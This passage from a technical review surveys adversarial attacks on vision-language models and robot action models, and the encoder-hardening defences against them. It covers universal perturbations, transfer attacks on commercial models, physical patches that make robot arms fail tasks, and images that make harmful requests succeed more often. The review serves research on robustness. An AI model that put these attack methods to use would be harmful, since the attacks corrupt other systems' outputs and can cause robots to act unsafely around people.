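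The next table compares VEV-UAP with the best of up to three universal attacks on the encoder's final embedding. The captioning figures are the percentage of 5,000 test images whose caption changed enough for the attack to count as a success. The "clean" column shows how often two captions of the same unaltered image differed by that much.

| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, best other | Captions, VEV-UAP | VQAv2 accuracy, clean | VQAv2, best other | VQAv2, VEV-UAP |
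|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 9.2 | 46.6 | 95.3 | 80.0 | 69.6 | 0.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 6.9 | 91.4 | 99.1 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 46.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.0 | 93.4 | 97.7 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.8 | 92.4 | 98.7 | 78.8 | 45.7 | 42.8 |

VEV-UAP beats other attacks by a wide margin only on LLaVA 1.5. Under VEV-UAP, that model's accuracy was 0.3%, far below chance, because it often produced repeated or meaningless phrases instead of an answer. On Qwen2.5-VL, VEV-UAP improves on the older kind of attack by three points in question answering. JPEG compression at quality 90 lowered VEV-UAP's captioning success rate to 49.1% on LLaVA 1.5 but only to 94.2% on Qwen2.5-VL.

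In visualizations of the encoder's internal state under attack, the values in some layers looked nearly the same whatever the picture showed, so the noise had largely replaced the information about the image. This may explain how one noise pattern can work on so many pictures.

The same noise also works on different LVLMs with the same encoder. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use EVA-CLIP, and one perturbation produced both of their rows in the table. Another perturbation, computed on a CLIP encoder, lowered VQAv2 accuracy on LLaVA 1.5 and on an older LLaVA, from 56.6% to 2.1%. VT-Attack also works on several LVLMs that share an encoder. The different projectors and language models in these tests didn't undo the damage. The tests aren't evidence of transfer between encoders, because models with the same encoder compute exactly the same embeddings from the altered picture.

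### Models with other encoders

Attacks are much weaker when the target model's encoder differs from the one used to compute the images. Mei and colleagues computed adversarial images on the ordinary CLIP encoder and tested them on mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, which have their own encoders. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the two models' captioning scores fell by only about 5%, while half that budget reduced LLaVA 1.5's score from 115.5 to 3.7. Images computed on adversarially trained encoders transferred better.

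An attacker who has the weights of the other encoder does far better. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) attacked four open LVLMs through each model's own encoder, with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The targeted attack paired 1,000 photographs with random target photographs, and a small language model judged whether the descriptions matched. The figures are success rates in percent.

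| Model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 93.7 | 9.2 |
| Granite-Vision 3.2 (2B) | 99.8 | 41.2 |
| FastVLM (7B) | 99.8 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 |

Kim and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-VL agree with those in the untargeted column, so CLIP is not the only encoder with this weakness. However, an attack computed on CLIP may not exploit the weakness in another encoder.

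Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, but their results look more like the product of a failed search than of a robust encoder. The attack's success rate fell slightly, to 1.6%, when they quadrupled the perturbation budget, even though the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does. They minimised squared distance for 50 steps, and Mei and colleagues had found Euclidean distance a poor choice for untargeted attacks.

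*Grounding-Driven Attack*, by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), examines why images computed on CLIP transfer badly to other LVLMs. The researchers marked the 20% of patches that mattered most to CLIP and the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA, then divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.112. Two random sets would give

$$\frac{0.2^2}{2\times 0.2-0.2^2}\approx 0.111,$$

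so the two models agreed no more than chance would predict. A map of the patches most relevant to a caption matched LLaVA's better, at 0.223.

Their attack, GDA, therefore concentrates the noise on the patches that a caption describes. With one CLIP encoder as the surrogate and a nominal budget of 8/255, VT-Attack spoiled 31.4% of captions on Qwen2.5-VL and 31.6% on InternVL3, and GDA spoiled 39.0% and 41.2%. The comparison favours GDA, because it treats 8/255 as an average. Its limit for a pixel is

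$$\varepsilon_{\text{pixel}}=0.2\,\varepsilon+0.8\,\varepsilon\,\frac{m}{\bar m},$$

where m is the pixel's relevance to the caption and m̄ is the average relevance. A pixel twice as relevant as average can change by more than 14 steps.

To attack commercial models, whose encoders are private, Zhang and colleagues searched for adversarial images using three CLIP encoders as surrogates and random changes to the input. VT-Attack succeeded on 64.3% of images with GPT-4o, 58.5% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 63.7% with GPT-5.4. GDA succeeded on 80.0%, 66.8% and 81.7%, respectively. These tests can't identify which tokens or layers of the private encoders failed, but they show that keeping an encoder private protects less against untargeted attacks than the results with a single surrogate suggest.

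## Hardening the vision encoder as a test of the explanation

Attacks on encoders show that shifting an image's embeddings can ruin an LVLM's answer. If unstable embeddings cause these failures, replacing the encoder with a more stable one, without changing the projector or the language model, should restore correct answers.

A perfectly stable encoder would have to pass this test. The picture reaches the language model only through the encoder, so if the vectors for the clean and the altered picture were identical, the answers would be too. Real hardened encoders only reduce the movement. Experiments can therefore measure how much performance returns when the embeddings move less, and whether hardening the later stages would work as well. (Cleaning the picture first, as Akbarian and colleagues did, leaves the encoder's weakness in place.)

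### Fine-tuning with and without labels

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a finished encoder and trains it further on images altered to fool its current weights. TeCoA, a method from 2023, does this for CLIP with the class labels of ImageNet. Let φ be the image encoder, and let s_k(z) be the cosine similarity between φ(z) and the text embedding of "A photo of a …" for class k. For training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, TeCoA solves

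$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{s_{y_i}(z)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(z)}}.$$

The inner maximisation uses PGD to find the altered image z that the encoder is most likely to misclassify. The outer minimisation then changes the weights so that the encoder classifies z correctly.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out that this objective compares images only with ImageNet class names, so the training can badly distort how the encoder represents anything else. Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, but an LVLM uses the vector without normalizing it. The projector may therefore receive vectors from a TeCoA encoder that are unlike any it was trained on.

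Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_org, and solves

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

The inner search is an untargeted embedding attack. The outer step pulls the altered image's embedding back to where the original encoder put the clean one. The clean image is also within the budget, so a low loss keeps its embedding near its original position too. If the inner maximum for an image is L, the new embeddings of the clean and altered versions both lie within √L of the old clean embedding, and so within 2√L of each other.

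The new encoder can go into an existing LVLM without further training because the projector and the language model still receive roughly the vectors they learned to use. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train it originally. Xu and colleagues also fine-tune an encoder to defend robot models.

However, FARE's loss applies to the class token, as Mei and colleagues note, but LLaVA reads the patch tokens. The bound of 2√L does not cover the patch tokens, so only experiments can show whether they become more stable too.

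### LLaVA with a new encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues put the hardened encoders into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 and changed nothing else. They then computed new attacks on each complete model, using gradients through the language model as well as the encoder. They ran 100 steps of APGD against several correct captions or answers, set aside the images whose scores had already collapsed, and attacked the rest again at higher numerical precision. The scores under attack come from 500 images per data set. The table again gives CIDEr scores on MSCOCO and percent accuracy on VQAv2.

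| Encoder (training budget) | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

Against attacks at 2/255, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 recovers about half of what the original model lost. Against attacks at 4/255, it recovers about a third of the loss in captioning and two fifths on VQAv2. The stability of the class token evidently carries over partly to the patch tokens.

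Another experiment isolates the encoder better because it tests each encoder on the same altered images. Images computed at 4/255 on the original LLaVA lower its captioning score to 3.1. On the same images, LLaVA scores 105.3 with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 and 115.5 with the one trained at 2/255, about as high as on clean images. The language model can therefore describe these images when it receives usable vectors. This doesn't show that FARE is stable in general, since any encoder that these images failed to fool would give a similar result.

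Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images using OpenFlamingo, which joins the same CLIP encoder to a different language model. These images lowered the original LLaVA's score to 25.5. Like Kim and colleagues' noise, they also worked on another model with the same encoder.

### The cost on clean images

Hardening makes the encoder less accurate on ordinary pictures. With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA's clean score falls by 11% in captioning and 8% on VQAv2. On TextVQA, which tests the reading of text in pictures, it falls by 26%, from 37.1% to 27.6%. Reading probably suffers most because letters consist of fine detail, and an encoder that learns to ignore small changes in pixels may lose some of that detail. The drops are larger with TeCoA, at 24%, 15% and 44% respectively.

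The perturbation budget used in training controls the trade-off between performance and robustness. Training FARE at 2/255 reduces performance by only 5% in captioning and 4% on VQAv2, but it protects less against attacks at 4/255.

The hardened models also make more mistakes about which objects are present. The POPE benchmark measures this with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. LLaVA's F1 score, which is lowered by both invented and missed objects, falls from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

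### Adding captions to the training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add captions to FARE's objective. Their method, DAFT, uses the loss

$$\max\big(\cos(\phi(z),g(t^-))-\cos(\phi(z),g(t^+))+0.2,\ 0\big)+0.5\,\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where g is CLIP's text encoder, t⁺ is the picture's own caption, and t⁻ is the wrong caption in the batch that lies closest to the altered image. The first part is zero once the right caption beats the closest wrong one by at least 0.2. The second part is FARE's loss. As in FARE, the attacker raises the total and the training lowers it.

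DAFT was trained on MSCOCO at 4/255, and the older methods were retrained on the same photographs. All the encoders were then tested in LLaVA 1.5 with a similar attack through the whole model. Under attack at 4/255, DAFT scored 48.1 in captioning, compared with 45.2 for FARE and 4.1 for the original CLIP. On VQAv2, DAFT scored 34.5%, FARE 33.0% and CLIP 1.5%. On clean images, DAFT scored slightly lower than FARE, with 105.3 against 107.8 in captioning and 66.7% against 67.6% on VQAv2. Captions therefore help a little, but most of the protection comes from FARE's part of the loss.

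One ablation is hard to reconcile with the formula. When the researchers replaced the closest wrong caption with the most distant one, the average captioning score at 2/255 fell to 6.7. The comparison with such a distant caption should usually add nothing to the loss, leaving only FARE's part, which scored 39.2 on its own.

### Training on attacked images from the start

FARE and DAFT slightly adjust an already trained CLIP. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained an encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch on attacked images. They used CLIP's contrastive loss, but altered each image to make it match the wrong captions. Training went through more than 5 billion image-caption samples and took about a week on a large cluster. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested several existing encoders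 of this kind, including AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA.

These encoders don't reproduce CLIP's embeddings, so LLaVA's usual training has to be repeated with each one. This makes the experiment a less pure test than replacing the encoder alone. But the training uses clean pictures, so the language model isn't trained to resist attacks, and the extra robustness should still come from the encoder.

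The next table compares DAFT and the two newer encoders with FARE at 8/255, twice the budget used to train FARE and DAFT. Every attack goes through the whole model. The three studies used different samples and different versions of FARE, so each encoder should be compared with the FARE row below it.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
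| DAFT | 105.3 | 30.6 | 25.2 | 5.8 |
| FARE, same test | 107.8 | 28.3 | 26.4 | 5.3 |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 76.4 | 42.7 | 17.7 |
| FARE, same test | 106.8 | 30.4 | 26.2 | 4.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
| FARE, same test | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0 | 5.7 |

In all three studies, the original CLIP scored between 121 and 122 on captioning clean images and below 3 under attack, and it scored zero on TextVQA under attack. ΔCLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L come within two points of its clean captioning score and are far more robust than FARE. Much of the clean accuracy that FARE loses is therefore lost because of its method, not because robustness requires it. ΔCLIP has the advantage of a larger network than CLIP's, but AdvXLCLIP-L does not.

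Malik and colleagues blame FARE's weaker results on the requirement to stay close to CLIP's embeddings. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that requirement, because AdvXLCLIP-L was also trained on far more data and with captions. Dropping the requirement is not enough by itself to beat FARE. An encoder adversarially trained only to classify ImageNet images averaged 7.3 over two captioning tests at 8/255, below FARE's 13.0, although it was also a smaller model.

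Measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack as well as its budget. Malik and colleagues first attacked FARE at 8/255 with a single run of APGD against one correct caption, which left a score of 48.6 on MSCOCO. The attack in the table, which uses several captions and a second pass, lowered the score to 17.9, so testing with only the weaker attack would have overstated FARE's robustness.

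### Hardening the language model instead

Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA's later stages on attacked images. Their standard procedure updates the projector and the language model but leaves the encoder unchanged. There are four cases, depending on which encoder is used and whether the later stages were trained on attacked images. The table shows each case's average CIDEr score on two captioning tests and average accuracy on four sets of questions.

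| Encoder | Training of the later stages | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Ordinary | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Original CLIP | On attacked images | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Ordinary | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | On attacked images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

A robust encoder restores a good part of the performance even when the language model has never seen an attack. Training the language model on attacks while keeping the original encoder restores nothing and ruins many answers about clean pictures. This contrast is the best evidence for the explanation. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried adversarial training of LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, and the model collapsed. A plausible reason is that the attack removes so much information from the original encoder's output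 that too little remains for the later stages to use.

The encoder is not the only cause, though. Once it is robust, training only the later stages adds 4.3 points on questions and 1.9 on captions. The language model can evidently learn to tolerate some of the remaining movement in the embeddings, so its sensitivity must have contributed to the failures. The failures that remain with AdvXLCLIP-L don't prove this, because its embeddings still move under attack.

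A direct measurement of the embeddings fits this account. After the projector, the cosine similarity between the features of clean and attacked images was 0.53 with the original CLIP and about 0.95 with the most robust model, which correspond to angles of about 58° and 18°. If the 0.95 comes from the same attack as the table, the most robust model still loses more than half its captioning score when its features turn by only 18°. Average similarity is therefore an incomplete measure of the damage, perhaps because the attack concentrates the remaining movement in directions that strongly affect the language model's output.

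### What remains broken

Attacks on the patch tokens alone still work against hardened encoders. At 8/255, Mei and colleagues' VEAttack lowered LLaVA's captioning score from 102.4 to 48.6 with FARE and from 88.3 to 25.3 with TeCoA. FARE's higher score under attack overstates its robustness, because images computed on TeCoA lowered the FARE model's score to 25.1. The search on FARE's own gradients did not find these much more damaging images, although they were within the same budget.

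Hardened encoders also help attackers who need a surrogate. With perturbations of up to 16/255, adversarial images computed on the original CLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's captioning score from 96.7 to 55.2, while those computed on FARE lowered it to 8.9. Images from the original CLIP lowered Qwen-VL's score by only about 5%, while images from FARE lowered it by 27%. Mei and colleagues suggest that fooling a robust encoder takes larger changes to the features, which also disturb other models. Publishing a hardened encoder can therefore protect its users while making unprotected models easier to attack.

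Targeted attacks that fail against a hardened encoder at a small budget can succeed at a larger one. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output each of six chosen sentences, using 25 pictures per sentence. At 4/255, they succeeded every time with the original encoder and never with FARE trained at that budget. In *Double Visual Defense*, the success rate against FARE was 1.7% at 8/255 and 65% at 16/255. Malik and colleagues report that targeted attacks already largely succeeded against FARE at 8/255. They ran 10,000 steps, twice as many as in *Double Visual Defense*, which may explain the difference. Schlarmann and colleagues had found that an attack with 500 steps succeeded much less often than one with 10,000.

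A targeted attack can spoil the caption even when it fails. In the 8/255 test, where 1.7% of the attacks succeeded, the FARE model's captions averaged a CIDEr score of only 57.9.

A robust encoder does not stop harmful requests that succeed without an altered picture. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 such requests. With an unaltered picture, 12 succeeded with the original encoder and 13 with FARE. When the picture was altered by up to 16/255 to encourage compliance, 24 succeeded with the original encoder and 15 with FARE, so FARE removed most of the increase. At 64/255, 36 succeeded with the original encoder and 23 with FARE. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

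## From vision-language models to robots: the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and an instruction, such as an order to put a bowl on a plate, and outputs movements for a robot arm instead of text. Xu and colleagues argue that VLAs are probably open to attacks on their embeddings:

1. Attacks on embeddings are generally highly effective against LVLMs.
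2. Developers build VLAs on LVLMs.
3. VLAs therefore probably have similar weaknesses.

The conclusion follows only if the weakness persists after training on robot data and disturbed embeddings change the robot's movements. Xu and colleagues tested only the second condition, because they computed their attacks on VLAs rather than on the underlying LVLMs. A 2026 study tested whether VLAs inherit the weakness from those LVLMs.

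### A visible patch instead of faint noise

Most of the attacks on LVLMs add faint noise to the whole picture. That requires control over every pixel that reaches the model, which someone standing near a robot doesn't have. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the noise with a patch, a small square that an attacker could print and place in the camera's view. If v is the camera image, δ the patch and p a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the model receives

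$$v\oplus\delta=(1-p)\odot v+p\odot\delta,$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch measures 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, or 5% of the area. Its pixels can take any value, and one patch has to work on every image.

This is a different threat from faint noise, though not necessarily a stronger one. In the earlier linear example with weights of ±0.001, noise of 8/255 across the whole image shifted the output by about 4.72. The patch covers only 7,500 inputs but can set each of them to 0 or 1. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the best choice changes an input by 0.5 on average, and the total shift is

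$$7{,}500\times0.001\times0.5=3.75.$$

The totals are similar, but the patch concentrates its effect in one place. In an encoder that divides the image into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, the patch touches at most 25. The tokens for the other squares change only because attention passes information between squares.

A patch this small also needs large changes in its pixels. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) limited how far each pixel value in a patch could move from its starting image. With a limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), the patch made the robot fail at most 8.2% of the tasks it otherwise completed. With a limit of 0.1, the robot failed 97% of them. Their attack has a different objective from Xu and colleagues', but the jump suggests that pixel changes large enough to ruin captions when spread over the whole image may have little effect inside a small square.

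### The two losses

Xu and colleagues call their method the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). It maximises two losses together. Let pᵢ be image token i without the patch, p′ᵢ the same token with the patch, and wⱼ the embedding of word j in the instruction. The patch contrastive loss separates clean tokens from patched ones:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{patch}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i,p_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(p_i,p_j')/\tau)}.$$

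This loss has the same form as CLIP's training loss, but the attacker increases it. It is high when a clean token is more similar to the patched tokens at other positions than to the patched token at its own position.

The image-instruction alignment loss measures how much the patch changes the similarity between image tokens and words:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p_i',w_j)\big|.$$

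Because of the absolute value, the loss rewards a change in either direction, even one that brings the picture closer to the instruction. (The October 2025 version of the paper swaps the headings of the two formulas but assigns them correctly in the combined objective.) After rescaling the losses to a similar size, Xu and colleagues weighted the contrastive loss at 0.8 and the alignment loss at 0.2.

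The attacker needs the parameters of the encoders that produce these embeddings, but not those of the language model that turns them into actions. Xu and colleagues call the attack "model-agnostic" because the same procedure works on different VLAs, though they computed a patch specific to each model.

### Results in simulation

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. Xu and colleagues ran each task 50 times and averaged the failure rates over three random seeds. They tested three models. OpenVLA uses one camera. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA further trained with a different recipe, and π0, a separate design, also use a camera on the robot's wrist. For these two models, they pasted an independent patch into each camera's view.

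The table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over the four suites. In the last column, the attacker computed the patch on the base VLA from which the victim was fine-tuned.

| Victim | No patch | Random patch | EDPA | EDPA from base VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 | 75.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 | 29.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 | 23.9 |

EDPA raises the failure rate by 74.7 percentage points on OpenVLA, 62.0 on OpenVLA-OFT and 31.4 on π0, so disturbing the embeddings is enough to change what these robots do.

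Wang et al. (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, had already attacked OpenVLA through the whole model. Their UADA pushes the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones, and their UPA disturbs the direction of the arm's movement. In Xu and colleagues' tests, both made OpenVLA fail 97.4% of the time. All three attacks produce failure rates so close to 100% that we can't tell from the OpenVLA results which is strongest.

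Random patches also do harm, so the unpatched failure rate is the wrong baseline for judging the attack. On OpenVLA, a patch of random noise accounts for 21.4 of the 74.7 points. Covering part of the scene could explain some of this. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) placed patches where they would not cover objects, and a random patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate only from 23.5% to 28.3%. But covered objects can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues nearly eliminated the harm from random patches by retraining the encoder, and retraining cannot recover an object the patch hides.

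A patch can work on tasks other than the ones it was computed on. Patches computed on the Spatial suite made OpenVLA fail every time on the other three suites. On those same three suites, OpenVLA-OFT failed 55.1% of the time on average, and π0 failed 48.3% of the time.

Access to the victim's own encoder matters much more. With patches from the base VLA, the margin over a random patch shrinks from 53.3 points to 28.4 on OpenVLA, and from 26.7 to 4.5 on π0. An attacker who has only the public base model therefore loses much of the effect. The drop also suggests that fine-tuning changed the encoders, since an unchanged encoder would have produced the same embeddings in both tests.

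### What each loss contributes

Xu and colleagues also varied the relative weight of the two losses, from using only one to using only the other. On OpenVLA, either loss was effective by itself. On OpenVLA-OFT, the weighting made little difference, though the failure rate peaked slightly when the contrastive loss had a weight of 0.2. On π0, the failure rate rose clearly with the weight of the contrastive loss. Separating clean from patched tokens therefore worked at least reasonably well on all three models, while changing the tokens' similarity to the instruction was less effective on π0.

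Xu and colleagues anticipated a problem with the alignment loss, because some VLAs already connect images and language poorly. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the underlying LVLMs. Their image and instruction embeddings are already badly aligned on robot data, so an attack has little alignment to disrupt.

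Pang and colleagues also identify a limitation of the contrastive loss. If a patch lowers the cosines between a clean token and all the patched tokens by the same amount, the change cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the loss stays the same even though every token has moved. They therefore add a term that directly lowers the cosine between each clean token and its patched version.

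### Testing whether the weakness is inherited

Pang and colleagues tested Xu and colleagues' inference by giving the attacker only the LVLM that the robot model was built from. OpenVLA and another VLA, UniVLA, both come from Prismatic-7B. They used Prismatic-7B to compute patches covering 5% of the image, then pasted them at random positions in LIBERO. Their strongest patch disturbs the image tokens after the projector. It also suppresses evidence in the language model's intermediate vectors of the objects, attributes and spatial relations named in the instruction.

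The table gives average failure rates, converted from the success rates that they report.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 6.9 |
| Random noise | 51.0 | 32.5 |
| Plain grey | 51.9 | 25.7 |
| EDPA's losses on Prismatic-7B | 53.8 | 40.9 |
| Pang and colleagues' patch | 66.8 | 54.1 |

A patch created without access to any VLA can therefore make one fail more often, which supports the inference. But with EDPA's own losses, the patch beats a random one by only 2.8 points on OpenVLA and 8.5 on UniVLA. The stronger patch gains 15.8 and 21.6 points, still far less than the 53.3 that EDPA gained on OpenVLA with access to the victim's encoder.

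The comparison may be somewhat unfair to EDPA. Pang and colleagues say its contrastive loss acts on tokens before the projector, but Xu and colleagues define the encoder's output as already projected into the language model's space. If the reimplementation used tokens from before the projector, it may be weaker than the original.

How well patches transfer to OpenVLA also depends on which model they were made on. Patches from LLaVA 1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language backbone but not its vision encoder, produced a failure rate of 56.2%. Patches from PaliGemma-3B, which shares neither, produced 51.3%, about the same as random noise. Sharing a language backbone is evidently not enough for patches to transfer well, which fits the evidence from LVLMs that the vision encoder matters most.

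On π0.5, the successor to π0, the inherited weakness almost disappears. Pang and colleagues' strongest patch, computed on π0.5's ancestor PaliGemma-3B, raised the failure rate from 3.4% to 6.4%, compared with 5.4% for random noise. One explanation they give is that training π0.5 changed much of the original model, so its embeddings may no longer match PaliGemma-3B's. They also suggest that the way π0.5 generates actions smooths out disturbances, but Tae and Lee's results make this second explanation doubtful.

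### The step that produces the action

Instead of writing actions as tokens, π0 and π0.5 start from random numbers and refine them into a sequence of movements, a method called flow matching. At step k, the model computes a direction u from the current numbers A_k and the observation o (the images, the instruction and the robot's state), then moves a tenth of the way along it:

$$A_{k+1}=A_k+\tfrac1{10}\,u(A_k,o).$$

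Tae and Lee's attack, DRIFT, chooses the patch that most changes u at the first step, which requires gradients through the complete model. They put a single patch in the wrist camera's view and measured the percentage of tasks that the robot completed without the patch but failed with it. Testing with a random patch measures how much harm comes from covering part of the view.

| Attack | π0 | π0.5 |
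|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| UADA | 13.2 | 30.5 |
| EDPA | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| DRIFT | 99.8 | 99.3 |

The patches on π0 were 32 pixels wide, except for EDPA's, which was ineffective at that size and was widened to 64 pixels, covering about 8% of the image. All the patches on π0.5 were 64 pixels wide. EDPA's result on π0 is roughly compatible with Xu and colleagues' figures, which come to 37% on the same measure with patches in both cameras. On π0.5, EDPA did less harm than random noise.

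The high failure rates under DRIFT show that iterative refinement doesn't make these models safe. When Tae and Lee disturbed a single early step and left the rest clean, the error shrank at first but then grew about threefold. π0.5 resists EDPA, but it has a serious weakness that an attack on the encoder's output doesn't expose. As with LVLMs, access to the later stages gives the attacker a clear advantage.

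Small errors in movement can make a robot fail its task. DRIFT changed π0's actions by an average of 8.5% of the largest possible deviation, compared with 5.4% for EDPA and 3.6% for a random patch. Under DRIFT, the robot typically closed its gripper within the first few steps and then moved on holding nothing. Pang and colleagues' patch shifted OpenVLA's actions only slightly further than random noise did on the Spatial suite, yet the success rate was 39.0% with the patch and 66.2% with the noise. One badly timed movement can make a task fail, so the failure rate is a poor measure of how far the embeddings, or even the actions, have moved.

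### Patches that resemble robot arms

The patches that Xu and colleagues generated contain shapes resembling a robot arm, more strongly for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT than for π0. They attribute the resemblance to overfitting. Robot data sets are small, and most of their images come from a fixed camera that always has the arm in view, so the encoder may learn to respond too strongly to arms. On this account, π0 is more robust because its original training also included wrist-camera images. But π0 differs from OpenVLA in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge such differences among the models generally.

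Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, offer another explanation. A VLA has to find its own arm in the picture before it can plan a movement, and a patch that resembles an arm makes it plan from the wrong place. A strong response to arms would then be a normal part of the task, not a sign of overfitting. Their attack weakens the features of the real arm. It then pulls the patch's tokens alternately towards words such as "robot" and "claw" and towards the average embedding of a real arm:

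$$\mathcal L_{\text{vis}}=1-\frac1{|\Omega|}\sum_{j\in\Omega}\cos(z_j,\,a),$$

where zⱼ is a token inside the patch area Ω and a is the arm's average embedding. The attacker lowers this loss. With patches made from real-world images and tested in simulation, the average failure rate over 12 victim models was 63.7%, at least 42 points above earlier attacks. Even a plain picture of an arm beat several optimised patches.

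*VLA-Hijack* gives the self-location account some support, since making the patch resemble an arm evidently helps the attack transfer. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) also found that an adversarial patch introduces strong robot-like features at its location in the encoder's output. But the resemblance isn't necessary, since the patches in *When Robots Obey the Patch* also transfer between VLAs and don't look like arms.

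Both explanations weaken the case that VLAs inherit their vulnerability from LVLMs. Whether a VLA overfits to arms or uses them to locate itself, it learns to do so from robot data. Part of the vulnerability that EDPA exploits may therefore arise when developers turn an LVLM into a VLA, and studies of LVLMs would give no evidence about that part.

### Transfer from one VLA to another

The attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, called UPA-RFAS, also works mainly by moving embeddings. It pushes the patched image's features away from those of the clean image, and adds losses that draw the language model's attention to the patch and make the patch resemble words for actions and directions. During the search, it adds faint noise that counteracts the patch, so the patch has to work on a slightly hardened model.

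Lu and colleagues computed the patches on versions of OpenVLA and tested them on other models in LIBERO. The table gives average failure rates, again converted from success rates.

| Victim | No patch | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 1.8 | 94.3 | 59.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 3.0 | 56.5 | 38.5 |
| π0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 16.5 |

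The patches transfer well between OpenVLA and its descendants but poorly to π0. DRIFT's patches also transferred poorly, breaking 8.9% of tasks when moved from π0 to π0.5 and 24.7% when moved from π0.5 to π0.

The paper explains transfer by a roughly linear relation between the two models' features. If a matrix A maps surrogate features to victim features with an error that changes by at most ε_E, a shift Δz in the surrogate causes a shift Δg in the victim of at least

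$$\|\Delta g\|\ge\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|-\varepsilon_E.$$

The measured fit explains about 65% of the variation in the victim's features, so the error could still be large. The researchers also report that the strongest correlations between the two sets of features are close to 1, but the bound depends on the direction that A preserves least. Although the inequality is correct, these measurements don't show that the guaranteed shift is large.

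The ablations are more informative. They use the patch from real images and the separate OpenVLA-OFT models, where the full attack produces a failure rate of 38.5%. Removing the feature losses lowers the rate to 14.3%, while removing the attention loss lowers it only to 37.5% and removing the word-based loss only to 36.5%. Most of the attack's effect comes from moving the features, as in EDPA. The failure rate also depends heavily on patch size, rising from 20.3% when the patch covers 3% of the image to 79.3% when it covers 10%.

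### Hardening the robot's encoder

Xu and colleagues' defence fine-tunes the vision encoder 𝓔 to stay close to the original encoder's output on clean images, whether or not the image contains a patch:

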